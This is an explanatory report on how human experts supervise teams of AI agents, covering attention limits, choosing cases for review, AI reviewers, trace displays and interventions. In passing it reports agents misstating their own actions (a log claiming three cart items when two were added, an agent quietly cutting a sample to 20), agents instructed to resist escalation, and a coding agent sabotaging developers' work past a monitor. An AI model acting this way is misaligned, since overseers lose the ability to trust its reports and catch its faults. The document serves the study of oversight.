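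A weaker duty already applies to providers and deployers of AI systems in general. They originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

Organizations that want to prepare for the stricter rules still lack much of the detailed guidance. According to the European Parliament, the EU had published only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, and that standard covers providers' quality management.

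## How much of the expert's time does oversight take, and where should it go?

How many teams of agents one expert can supervise depends on how long each team runs by itself and how much attention it needs when it stops. Most hospitals and banks don't have enough staff to examine every result closely, so they also have to decide which cases get a full review.

### How many teams one person can supervise

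Robotics researchers worked out a simple upper limit on fan-out in the early 2000s. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), a paper on supervising robot fleets, cites a study from this field, *Fan-out: Measuring human control of multiple robots*. The reasoning behind the limit also applies to teams of AI agents.

Let N be the number of minutes a team runs unattended, and A the number of minutes of attention it then needs. The team's full cycle lasts N + A minutes and takes up A minutes of the overseer's time. The number of teams that one person can fit into a cycle is therefore

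fan-out = (N + A) / A = N / A + 1

While one team runs unattended, the overseer has time for N / A others. The "plus one" counts the team that is running.

Suppose an investigator supervises teams that draft reports on suspected money laundering. Each team works for 30 minutes and then needs 6 minutes of attention, so one person can handle at most 30 / 6 + 1 = 6 teams. If the investigator also needs 3 minutes after each switch between cases to remember who the suspects are and what the agents have found, the limit falls to 30 / 9 + 1 ≈ 4.3, or four teams.

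In the original example, the bank could raise the limit from 6 teams to 11 by letting the agents run for 60 minutes, or by cutting each of the investigator's checks to 3 minutes. Either change could make oversight worse. Longer runs give an early mistake more time to spread. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that greater autonomy can shorten the time available to intervene while increasing the number of systems each person supervises. A three-minute check may be as good as a six-minute one if the agents present their evidence more clearly. But the formula gives the same limit if the investigator just skips half the draft, so a fan-out figure means little without the catch rate.

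### Queues, alarms and fatigue

The formula gives a maximum that hardly anyone could sustain. With six teams, the investigator is busy for all 36 minutes of every cycle, and the teams must stop one after another on a perfect timetable.

Real cases vary in length, so teams have to wait for the investigator. In a standard queueing model, where the times vary randomly around the same averages of 30 and 6 minutes, the average wait is 8.5 minutes with six teams and 3.9 minutes with four. The investigator with six teams is still free about a fifth of the time, because sometimes no team needs attention and at other times several do.

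A wait of 8.5 minutes hardly matters for a report due in 30 days, but it could matter a great deal to a security analyst while an attacker is inside the network. The worst waits come when one cause, such as a database failure, stops every team at once. If six teams each need six minutes of the expert's time, the last one waits half an hour.

The formula also assumes that the overseer checks the last case of the day as carefully as the first, which approval fatigue makes unlikely. Tomašev and colleagues add that the best span of control depends on how much an organization values reliability relative to cost. A hospital might reasonably have a physician supervise two teams even when the formula allows six.

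### What people manage in practice

The best measurements so far come from programming. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people in their research organization at Microsoft who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three sessions, and most ran between two and four. Their personal maximum was typically between three and eight, although one described giving small, separate problems to 20 cloud sessions.

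All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took real effort. They missed requests for input and later found that an agent had been stuck, waiting for an answer. One person, after concentrating on a second session, could no longer remember or even find what they had told the agent in the first. The three minutes of recovery in the example above represent this kind of lost time. Overlapping work takes up more time because someone has to reconcile the results. One developer found that this took longer than doing the tasks one at a time.

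Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool that helps plan the work, summarizes each session and highlights agents that need attention. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and, at their busiest, supervised an average of one more agent at once. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. Better organization can let a person supervise more agents without making the agents' work easier to judge.

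Outside a research group, people seem to run fewer agents. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, which uses data from a software vendor, found that 84% of users ran only one or two at a time. Those who ran more still spent 80% of their time with a single agent. The data can't show whether they had reached the limit of their attention or just didn't need more agents.

Short unattended runs also keep fan-out low. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI systems in use across 26 fields. In 68% of them, the agents took at most ten steps before someone intervened.

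Intervening may be a smaller part of the expert's work than monitoring. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) recorded intervention times of 13.8 and 23.9 seconds for people working alongside web-browsing agents. Even so, participants were neutral about whether the agent had saved them time, and they were more satisfied with a version they did not have to monitor continuously. Current agents don't ask for help when they need it, so the person has to keep watching.

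These figures come from people doing programming or everyday web tasks. A physician who has to reconstruct a patient's history at each stop could take much longer than a developer to regain context.

### What supervision costs at an AI company

Anthropic has published one of the few accounts of a whole company working with agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. It concludes that human attention has become the bottleneck. Employees have responded with what the report calls "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools that make their work visible.

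*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that meta-work accounted for 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, up from 10%. The figure is a share of sessions, so it doesn't mean that employees spend 22% of their working hours managing agents. The report also found that agents were waiting for a person for 80% of the sessions' duration. The simple formula leaves out this queue. But an idle agent costs little, and *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the report does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

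Hochstein also gives the report's estimates of how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours of reading per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

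The engineers could not read it all even if they read for all 168 hours of the week. These estimates cover only reading, and checking a claim against a source takes much longer. Nobody needs to read every line an agent writes, but the finance figure suggests that full review can become impossible in ordinary professional work too.

Agents could make it easier to choose among their requests by indicating how urgent each one is. An Anthropic engineer quoted by Hochstein complained that they do this badly, like children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Anthropic is an unusual company with strong reasons to use its own product heavily, so these figures may be a better guide to where other organizations are heading than to where they are now.

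### Choosing which cases to review

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of allocating scarce attention, in which the cost of interrupting a person competes with the risk of an irreversible error. A simple rule makes this comparison explicit. Let p be the probability that a case contains a fault, h the reviewer's catch rate, L the loss from a fault that nobody catches, and c the cost of a review. Review is worth the cost if

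p × h × L > c

Suppose a review costs a bank $20, reviewers catch 60% of faults, and an uncaught fault costs $5,000. The bank should review a case if the probability of a fault is above 20 / (0.6 × 5,000), which is about 0.67%, or 1 in 150.

The fault rate that justifies review depends heavily on the loss a fault would cause. Review is worthwhile if at least one case in 1,500 is faulty when a fault would cost $50,000, but at least one in 15 must be faulty when it would cost $500. An agent team might therefore be right to send the expert a case that is almost certainly sound if a mistake in it would be serious enough.

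The rule so far ignores false corrections. If f is the false-correction rate and D the loss from each false correction, review is worth the cost if

p × h × L > c + (1 − p) × f × D

With a false-correction rate of 4% and a $500 loss for each one, the threshold doubles to 1.3%. If a false correction costs as much as an original fault, the threshold rises to 6.9%. Limiting what reviewers can change on their own therefore makes more cases worth reviewing.

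A department with a fixed number of staff may not be able to review every case above the threshold. It can rank cases by the loss each minute of review is likely to prevent, which is p × h × L divided by the length of the review. Suppose one case has a 20% chance of a $1,000 fault and takes 5 minutes to review, while another has a 1% chance of a $50,000 fault and takes 20 minutes. With a 60% catch rate, review prevents an average of $24 of losses per minute in the first case and $15 in the second, so the department should review the case with the possible $1,000 fault first.

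### When the confidence scores are wrong

The rule needs a good estimate of p. The agents' own confidence scores are the obvious source, but they would have to be extremely accurate to distinguish the cases the bank should skip from those it should check. With a threshold of 0.67%, the bank should skip a case only if the agents are more than 99.3% likely to be right. If an agent's 98% confidence is accurate, its work has a 2% chance of being faulty, which is three times the threshold.

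Suppose the agents process 1,000 cases and estimate a 10% chance of a fault in each of 100 cases and a 0.2% chance in each of the other 900. Under the simple rule, the bank reviews only the 100. If the estimates are right, reviewing the other 900 would cost $18,000 and prevent about $5,400 of losses, so the bank is right to skip them. But if 2% of those 900 are faulty, review would prevent $54,000 of losses. Skipping them would then leave the bank $36,000 worse off, and it couldn't discover the mistake from the 100 cases it reviews.

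Experts have good reason to doubt confidence scores. AMIE's confidence, for example, rose during conversations whether or not its diagnosis was right, so some of the cases that look safest may contain faults.

How well a system separates good work from bad can matter more than small differences in accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks. The second system probably gave a better indication of which tasks needed a person. An organization that compares agent teams only by accuracy would miss the difference in review work.

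An organization can find out whether it is skipping the right cases by reviewing a random sample of the cases it skips, but the sample has to be fairly large. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.67% of the skipped cases are faulty, a bank whose reviewers caught every fault would have to check about 450 and find nothing wrong. If its reviewers catch only 60% of faults, it would need to check about 750, at a cost of $15,000. That makes little sense for a batch of 900 cases, which the bank could review completely for $18,000, but it is affordable if the bank processes tens of thousands. Checking each sampled case more thoroughly would reduce the number needed.

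The software should choose the sample, because people tend to look where they already expect trouble. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that how closely they checked AI output depended on the apparent stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI. Repeated success made further checks seem less worthwhile. One participant became more careful again only after the AI cited a nonexistent article. People may not notice that they have started checking less, so it is better to measure how carefully they review than to ask them.

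### How Tiered Agentic Oversight escalates a case

Instead of relying on one agent's confidence, a team can have other agents decide whether a case needs more attention. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built such a system for medical safety. They modeled it on a hospital, where a nurse may pass a case to a physician and the physician may pass it to a specialist. It works in six steps:

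1. A recruiter agent reads the case and lists the expertise it needs, such as a pharmacist or a cardiologist.
2. A router agent summarizes the risks and assigns each expert agent to a tier. Up to three agents in tier 1 make a quick initial assessment, up to two in tier 2 examine the case in more depth, and one in tier 3 handles the most difficult cases.
3. Each agent reports a risk level (low, medium, high or critical), its confidence in that assessment from 0 to 1, its reasons, and whether the case should go to a higher tier.
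4. If a tier has several agents, they discuss the case for up to three turns and try to agree.
5. If any agent in the tier recommends escalation, or the group's consensus does, the next tier considers the case. It can accept the case or send it back with feedback.
6. A final agent reads all the opinions and discussions, then gives an overall risk level and a recommendation. The system can also ask for a human.

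In one example, a physician asked the system for a 50-word text message apologizing to a 21-year-old woman with kidney failure and a pacemaker for giving her the wrong medication. The recruiter called for a pharmacist, an internal medicine physician and an expert in ethics or risk management. The pharmacist agent rated the case high risk because of the patient's other conditions and escalated it. Tier 2 agreed, and the final rating was critical. The system recommended finding out immediately which drugs were involved and how they had affected the patient, whereas a single agent might only have written the apology.

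The escalation rule is cautious because a concern from one agent is enough to trigger it, but the next tier can reject the escalation. That tier accepted 85% of cases escalated from tier 1 and 70% of those from tier 2, and rejected the rest. Escalation also depends on the router's initial assignments. If the router assigns no agent to a higher tier, the system can't add one later, even if agents in lower tiers raise concerns.

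### What the tests found

Kim and colleagues tested the system on five medical safety benchmarks and report that it beat the alternatives on four. The margins were mostly small. On questions about medical triage (deciding which patients get treatment first), the system scored 62.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 57.1% for the best alternatives.

They then removed or rearranged parts of the system to see which ones mattered, mostly using a benchmark of unethical or unsafe medical requests:

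- Taking out tier 1 reduced safety most, and taking out tier 3 reduced it least. Tier 1 had three agents and tier 3 had one, so part of this difference may come from the number of agents removed.
- Putting every agent in the same tier lowered the safety score by at least 3.2% compared with the full system.
- Putting the strongest models in tier 1 and weaker ones above them was nearly as safe as using the strongest models everywhere. The reverse order was less safe.
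- Letting agents discuss cases within and between tiers raised the score from 4.81 to 4.93 out of 5.
- When the researchers told some agents to play down risks and resist escalation, safety fell, but less than it did in two other multi-agent systems.

The most useful result for builders concerns the order of the models. If a weak model screens cases to save money and a strong model handles only the difficult ones, any case the weak model wrongly labels safe never reaches the strong one. The models in these tests are now old, but the same reasoning applies whenever one reviewer controls what the next one sees.

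Six physicians also took part in a study of 20 triage scenarios, making their own decision in each before reviewing the system's assessments. The system was right in 8 scenarios (40%) without their feedback and 12 (60%) with it. The feedback corrected four wrong answers and did not make any right answers wrong. The physicians working alone averaged 51.8%.

This is encouraging, but it rests on four changed answers. If feedback were equally likely to help or to harm, four changes would all go in the same direction about one time in eight. The meaning of "correct" is also uncertain. The triage benchmark asks for the choice that fits a particular ethical principle, such as fairness. If the 20 scenarios were of the same kind, the scores don't measure medical accuracy. The physicians agreed moderately well about whether human oversight was necessary, but hardly at all about whether the system had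 dealt with the safety risks.

The system tended to ask for a human when its final agent was more confident, which surprised the researchers. Most scores above 0.90 were for cases the system rated as high or critical risk. The score measures how sure an agent is of its risk assessment, and an agent that is 95% sure a patient is in danger has good reason to call a physician. Asking for help because the stakes are high also fits the selective-review rule, in which a large potential loss can justify reviewing a case that is probably sound.

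A physician may never see a case that tier 1 wrongly rates as low risk, so random samples should include cases that stopped at tier 1 as well as cases that a higher tier sent back.

### Letting AI reviewers check first

The main argument for AI reviewers is their price. With a small model, Tiered Agentic Oversight took about 19 seconds per case and cost a little over a tenth of a cent. For the price of one $20 expert review, an organization could run it on roughly 15,000 cases. AI reviewers can therefore examine every case, and the expert can spend longer on the ones they flag.

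Whether this works depends on how many faults the AI reviewer finds. Suppose a bank's agents produce 10,000 cases, of which 2% are faulty. An AI reviewer flags some of them, including 5% of the sound ones, and an expert reviews only the flagged cases. The expert again catches 60% of the faults they see. The last two columns of the table show how many faulty cases remain if the expert never spoils a sound case and if they spoil 4% of the sound cases they review.

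| Arrangement | Cases the expert reviews | Cost of expert review | Faulty cases left, no false corrections | Faulty cases left, 4% false corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | $0 | 200 | 200 |
| Expert reviews everything | 10,000 | $200,000 | 80 | 472 |
| AI reviewer finds 80% of faults | 650 | $13,000 | 104 | 124 |
| AI reviewer finds 40% of faults | 570 | $11,400 | 152 | 172 |

If the expert never introduces a fault into a correct case, full review leaves the fewest faults. The better AI reviewer lets through 24 more, which cost $120,000 at $5,000 each, but it saves $187,000 in expert time, so it costs less overall. The weaker AI reviewer lets through 72 more faults than full review, which cost $360,000, so the bank would lose money by using it. An AI reviewer breaks even with full review when it finds about 69% of the faults.

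The risk of false corrections is a much stronger reason to use AI reviewers. An expert who checks all 10,000 cases spoils 392 sound ones and fixes only 120 faulty ones. About a quarter of flagged cases are faulty, or one in seven with the weaker reviewer, so an expert who checks only those sees more faults per case and has far fewer sound cases to spoil. Experts may also pay closer attention when they regularly find faults.

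Shared faults are the main argument against relying on AI reviewers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewing agents may make correlated errors, especially if they run on the same underlying model. In the earlier example, the checker that misses 20% of another model's errors might miss 37% to 68% of its own model's. It would then find only 32% to 63% of the errors, below the 69% needed to break even with full review by an expert who makes no false corrections. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly says that AI agents that monitor others are exposed to the same risks as the agents they monitor, and adds that monitoring can identify a problem without preventing it.

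An AI reviewer's warning is also useless if the expert ignores it. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that a coding agent had sabotaged their work. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code. Some said they hadn't thought much about the warnings.

AI reviewers are most useful where a single mistake does little harm and they can compare the agents' work with reliable records. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites research by Zhu and colleagues, who found that human oversight is hardest to scale up where work is easy to produce and hard to verify. An AI reviewer's approval also deserves the least trust in those cases, so an expert should review the work directly if a mistake would be serious.

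In the example with the better AI reviewer, the bank could have its expert review the 650 flagged cases, the 100 others with the largest potential losses, and 250 chosen at random from the rest. That makes 1,000 reviews, a tenth of the number full review would take. If the AI reviewer really finds 80% of faults, the random checks should turn up about 8 faulty cases over 12 such batches. If it finds only 40%, they should turn up about 23, and the bank would know it needs a better AI reviewer.

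## What must an expert be shown to understand what the agents did?

An expert who opens a finished case has five questions about it:

- What did the agents conclude?
- What evidence supports the conclusion?
- Which agent contributed each part?
- Where did the agents disagree?
- What did none of them check?

Builders mostly present the work in one of four ways: the full trace, a written summary, a diagram of the workflow, or links to sources. None of these lets an expert answer all five questions well.

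| Question | Full trace | Summary | Diagram | Source links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Yes, among much else | Yes | Only in outline | No |
| Evidence | Yes, among much else | Only what the writer mentions | Shows which step produced it | Yes, if the page looks as it did to the agent |
| Which agent | Yes | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Disagreement | Yes, if the agents voiced it | Easily lost | Only if the designer marks it | No |
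| What nobody checked | Only by noticing what is absent | Rarely | Abandoned paths, if recorded | A claim without a link is a hint |

The full trace of an agent's steps contains the most information, but little of it helps an expert. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 traces of agents doing web tasks, such as finding the cheapest apartment in a city. The agents took about 12 steps per task, and only about three of these contained anything a person would need to check the answer. The rest were mostly page loading, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

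Links to sources are much shorter, but a web link often opens a page without the filters and sorting the agent used. If the agent searched the wrong city, an expert who follows the link may not notice the mistake. Links into a fixed record, such as those in the tumor board summaries, avoid this problem but still can't show what the agent left out.

Agents usually write the summaries, so a summary's reliability depends on the agent. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. The users questioned the reliability of agents' summaries because the summaries often described actions without evidence that the agent had taken them.

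Experts find it hardest to learn what the agents did not check, or decided without telling anyone. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who give agents work that can last many hours. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another found that one wrong condition in the code had invalidated a whole experiment, but only because they knew the field well enough to suspect the result.

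Suh and colleagues then built Atlas, which draws a run as a tree. The tree shows the paths the agent pursued alongside those it postponed or ruled out, and gives the agent's reasons for setting those aside. Fourteen researchers rated the agent's decisions as clearer and their own workload as lower with Atlas than with an ordinary chat window and list of files. These ratings don't show whether the researchers would find more errors with Atlas. A tree also can't display a choice that the agent never recorded as one, which could easily be the case for the limit of 20 samples.

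For a team of agents, the overseer ideally needs a record that links each claim to its evidence and to the agent that found it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, found many systems that log sources or tool calls, but little that links the support for individual claims to records spanning several agents.

### Three studies of how people check a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how different displays affect people's ability to find an agent's errors. The studies had 12 participants each and used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The participants worked for a large technology firm and had used agents before. The researchers did not choose them for their knowledge of the tasks, which were everyday ones such as comparing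 ticket prices. The results therefore apply more to how people check an agent's work in general than to how a physician checks a diagnosis.

In the first study, participants used the system's normal display, which lists the plan, every action and periodic summaries beside screenshots of the browser. They ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the 12 completed attempts at this task, 10 ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer.

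The second study compared three shorter displays, with the full trace still available beside them:

- The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The Citation display explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The Specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a check mark beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, for example that the family did not want guest passes.

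Participants saw finished answers and judged whether they were correct. For some questions, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a right judgment.

| Display | Right judgments of wrong answers | Right judgments of correct answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

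Participants did best with the Specification, but they also took longest and went back to the full trace most often. Each display came with different questions, so easier questions may explain some of the gap. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show sensible steps while hiding an error within one of them.

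For the third study, the researchers linked the Specification to the full trace, so that clicking a requirement opened the passage or screenshot behind it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with one close to the original. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

| | Original display | New display |
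|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognized | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because participants stopped rejecting two correct answers. They recognized no more wrong answers than before, and they were more confident when they missed one. The time saved is also uncertain with so few participants, since the 95% confidence interval includes a small slowdown.

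The check marks may partly explain the extra confidence. The researchers prepared the displays by hand and marked a requirement as met whenever the agent wrote in its trace that it was, even if this was false. Software that copied these claims without checking them would make the same mistake. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the displays.

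The list of assumptions still seems worth keeping. Participants in the second study praised it, and some used it to find errors. It could be more useful to an expert, who may know that an assumption is false for a particular patient or customer.

### Faster and more confident, but not clearly more accurate

A test of HANSEL, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, showed a similar pattern. HANSEL picks out the web pages that an agent relied on and reopens them as the agent saw them, with the filters still set and the relevant passages highlighted. Fourteen people recruited through a university each checked eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for four answers and ordinary source links for the other four, and had the full list of the agent's steps in both cases.

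When participants ended up with the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with source links. Their confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. But when the agent was wrong, they found the right answer in 19 cases (68%) with HANSEL and 17 (61%) with the links, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were right.

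Diagrams did much better in another test. Yan and colleagues built VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram, and gave 20 people multiple-choice questions about 10 runs. Participants answered 95% correctly with the diagram and 76% with the ordinary log, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100.

The participants had different tasks, which may be why this result seems to contradict the Flowchart's poor one. Yan and colleagues asked participants what the agent had done, where it had failed and why. A diagram is good for finding a failed step, such as a command that the computer rejected, because the software can color it red. But when an agent reads the wrong price from a page, no step fails, so the software has nothing to color. An expert could therefore use a diagram to find out which agent did what, but would need the source to judge whether the conclusion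 is right.

### Why builders may leave transparency until later

Overseers can see only what builders have chosen to record. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 early adopters at one large technology organization who had built teams of agents and used them in their own work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer, and five had jobs such as product manager or designer.

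Developers, users and auditors need different kinds of transparency. Developers want to see what each agent knew at each moment, so they can find bugs. Users need to know what the system can't do, and may prefer a short account of how it works. Auditors need to trace where data came from and how the agents used it. These needs can conflict, because a log detailed enough for a developer may overwhelm a user, while a summary written for the user may omit what an auditor needs.

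One participant complained that agents "talk a lot and it's so much information" that it is hard to keep track. Another suggested matching the display to how the agents work. If the agents converse, the user could scroll through a group chat, and if they follow a business process, a diagram would make more sense.

The "Catch-22" in the title came from one participant. Organizations need transparency before they can trust agents with important work over the long term, but at the start they mainly want proof that the agents work. Transparency therefore gets little attention until organizations already depend on the system. Another participant said developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong.

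This is more a problem of timing than a paradox, since a builder can do both. But delay can do harm, because nobody can recover a message between agents that the software did not save. A hospital or bank could reduce the risk by requiring complete logs from the first trial, even if it designs the reviewer's screen later. The interviews took place at one company and covered builders' views, so they can't show what a physician or investigator would find useful.

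### How OrchVis layers goals, agents and conflicts

Zhou (2025), in *OrchVis*, proposes a display that keeps the agents' work out of sight until there is a problem. The example is a trip to San Francisco:

1. The orchestrator turns the user's request into goals, such as a flight, a hotel and an itinerary. The user can correct these before the agents start.
2. The top layer of the screen shows the main goals and the progress toward each one.
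3. A lower layer shows which agent is working on which goal and what tools it is using. The software hides this layer unless the user opens it.
4. A verifier compares the results with conditions attached to each goal, such as a maximum price.
5. If two results conflict, such as a flight and an evening show, the software highlights both goals. The user can then open the lower layer to see which agents are involved, along with possible solutions and their likely effects.

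The layers let a person start with the outcome and look at individual agents only where necessary. But the software checks whether the agents' results fit together, not whether the agents disagreed about the evidence. If one agent persuades another to accept a wrong figure, their results fit together and the screen shows no conflict. A goal can also appear complete because nobody thought to include an important condition.

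The verifier's score needs care too. It adds the share of hard constraints met (those the plan must satisfy) to the share of soft constraints met (preferences), multiplied by a weight λ:

S = hard met / total hard + λ × (soft met / total soft)

Suppose λ, the weight on preferences, is 0.5. A plan that breaks one of four hard constraints but meets every preference scores 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, while a plan that meets all four hard constraints but no preferences scores 1. The verifier separately reports whether each goal has been achieved, which is a safer guide than the score.

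Zhou leaves user testing of OrchVis to future work. The design is a reasonable way to deal with an overseer's limited attention, but there is no evidence yet that it helps people find more errors.

### Why an agent's account of itself is weak evidence

A trace mixes records of what an agent did with the agent's explanations of why. Software can record that an agent ran a certain search and received five results. But the agent's explanation for ignoring one of those results is text the model generated, and it may not describe what led to the decision.

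An agent's statements about its actions can be false. In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to an online food order and believed it, but the shopping cart contained only two.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents' statements about responsibility reflect how they behave toward a partner. In the study, 400 pairs of agents played a game that people had played in an earlier study. In each of 60 rounds, each agent chose one of nine locations, and locations with larger rewards carried a greater risk of attack by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint between their choices and shared the result. Each agent then divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner.

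The researchers used the players' choices to estimate how much weight each player gave to its partner's outcome. They also measured how much more credit players took for successes than blame for failures. People who gave their partner's outcome more weight showed less of this self-serving bias, with a correlation of −0.25. Among agents, the correlation was −0.15, and it fell to −0.04, too small to distinguish from zero, after the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were. An agent's statements about responsibility were therefore almost no guide to how much weight it gave to its partner's outcome.

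The agents' statements were somewhat related to their behavior, in that agents took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice, much as people did. People's statements are also a weak guide, since a correlation of −0.25 explains only about 6% of the variation. All the agents ran on one older model, Llama-3.3-70B, with instructions that gave them different attitudes to risk, so other models may behave differently.

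Okada and colleagues still caution against relying on agents' self-reports for oversight, and an overseer often has better evidence, such as an agent's drafts. If an agent writes that it followed the pharmacist agent's advice, the overseer can compare its drafts from before and after the advice to see whether the dose changed.

### The same faulty case, shown two ways

Suppose a bank's monitoring software raises an alert about a café owner who has been depositing large amounts of cash. A team of agents investigates and gives the human investigator this summary:

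"The customer runs two cafés and deposited $48,000 in cash over three months, well within the declared turnover of $40,000 a month. Searches found no match on sanctions lists. We recommend closing the alert."

The summary is clear and its arithmetic is right. The account received $16,000 a month in cash and $12,000 in card payments, for a total of $28,000. But one of the cafés closed last year, so the declared turnover is out of date and no longer explains the cash. An investigator who has only the summary would have no reason to suspect this.

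The software could instead present the same work as separate claims, each with a link to the record behind it:

| Claim | Agent and evidence | Disagreements and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| The customer deposited $48,000 in cash over three months | Transaction agent: account records | None reported |
| The deposits fit a turnover of $40,000 a month | Profile agent: form from three years ago | The transaction agent objects that cash has risen from 20% to 57% of takings, while card payments have halved |
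| The customer runs two cafés | Profile agent: the same form | Not confirmed, because the search of the business register failed |
| The customer is not on a sanctions list | Search agent: today's lists | The agent searched only for the owner's name |

The investigator can now see that two of the claims rest on the same old form, that an agent objected, and that a search failed. Looking up the cafés in the business register would reveal the closure. The final summary left out the objection, which can happen when agents compromise easily.

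Some evidence supports showing experts the sources without the agents' verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested 10 forms of AI assistance on people fact-checking AI-written sentences. Explanations, verdicts and confidence scores led people to rely on the AI too much. Search results and quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The bank could therefore hide the agents' recommendation to close the alert until the investigator has reached a view. But the study's participants were not professional fact-checkers, and the benefit disappeared as they gained practice.

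The evidence for showing people when an AI's assessments disagree is less encouraging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that considered both photos and specifications. Some participants could see what the AI had concluded from each. When the two assessments agreed, these participants followed the advice more often than the others, although it was right 75% of the time whether the assessments agreed or not. When the assessments disagreed, seeing the disagreement made no difference to people's decisions.

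Ignoring the disagreement did no harm in that experiment, because the researchers had made it unrelated to whether the advice was right. In the café case, though, the objection points to the fault. People may also respond to a disagreement by ignoring both sides. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions had advice from two AIs. When the AIs disagreed, the teams switched answers only 45% of the time, even if one of the AIs was right.

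Mishra and colleagues suggest explaining the conflict and how it affects the reliability of the advice. The bank's screen could add that, if the transaction agent is right, the cafés' turnover does not explain the deposits. The investigator would then know why the objection matters and which record could settle it.

Even this display would not have shown the gap if no agent had tried to search the business register, because there would have been no failed search to report. Investigators could list the necessary checks in advance, including whether the business is still open, and the software could then mark any check without supporting evidence.

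## How can an expert challenge and redirect the agents?

An expert who finds a fault can do anything from asking a question to shutting down the whole team. In the treatment plan described earlier, the agents recommended a full dose of a blood thinner because their only kidney test was eight months old. The table lists the cardiologist's possible responses, from lightest to heaviest, and what the software must provide for each to work.

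| Intervention | Example | What the system must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence | Ask which kidney test the dose relies on | A link from each claim to its source |
| Correct a fact | Enter last week's result | A record that every later agent reads, and a list of results that used the old value |
| Edit the output | Change the dose in the draft | Saved versions, and a warning if other sections still give the old dose |
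| Revise the plan | Add a search for tests at other hospitals | A plan that the expert can change during the run |
| Rerun one agent | Have the dosing agent calculate again | A saved state from before that agent ran, and a way to rerun the agents after it |
| Change an agent's instructions | Tell it to reject kidney tests over three months old | A choice between this case and all future cases, and tests of the new instructions |
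| Take over | Write the plan by hand | The evidence gathered so far, and a block on agents that are still acting |
| Stop | Halt the whole team | A stop that reaches every agent, and a list of actions already taken |

Interventions that discard more of the agents' work aren't necessarily harder for the expert. Stopping a team takes one click, while judging the evidence for a dose can take several minutes.

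Light interventions are most useful if they work during a run. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that accepts a message at any time and adds it to the conversation before the agent's next step. The agent keeps its work so far but has to figure out which parts the message affects.

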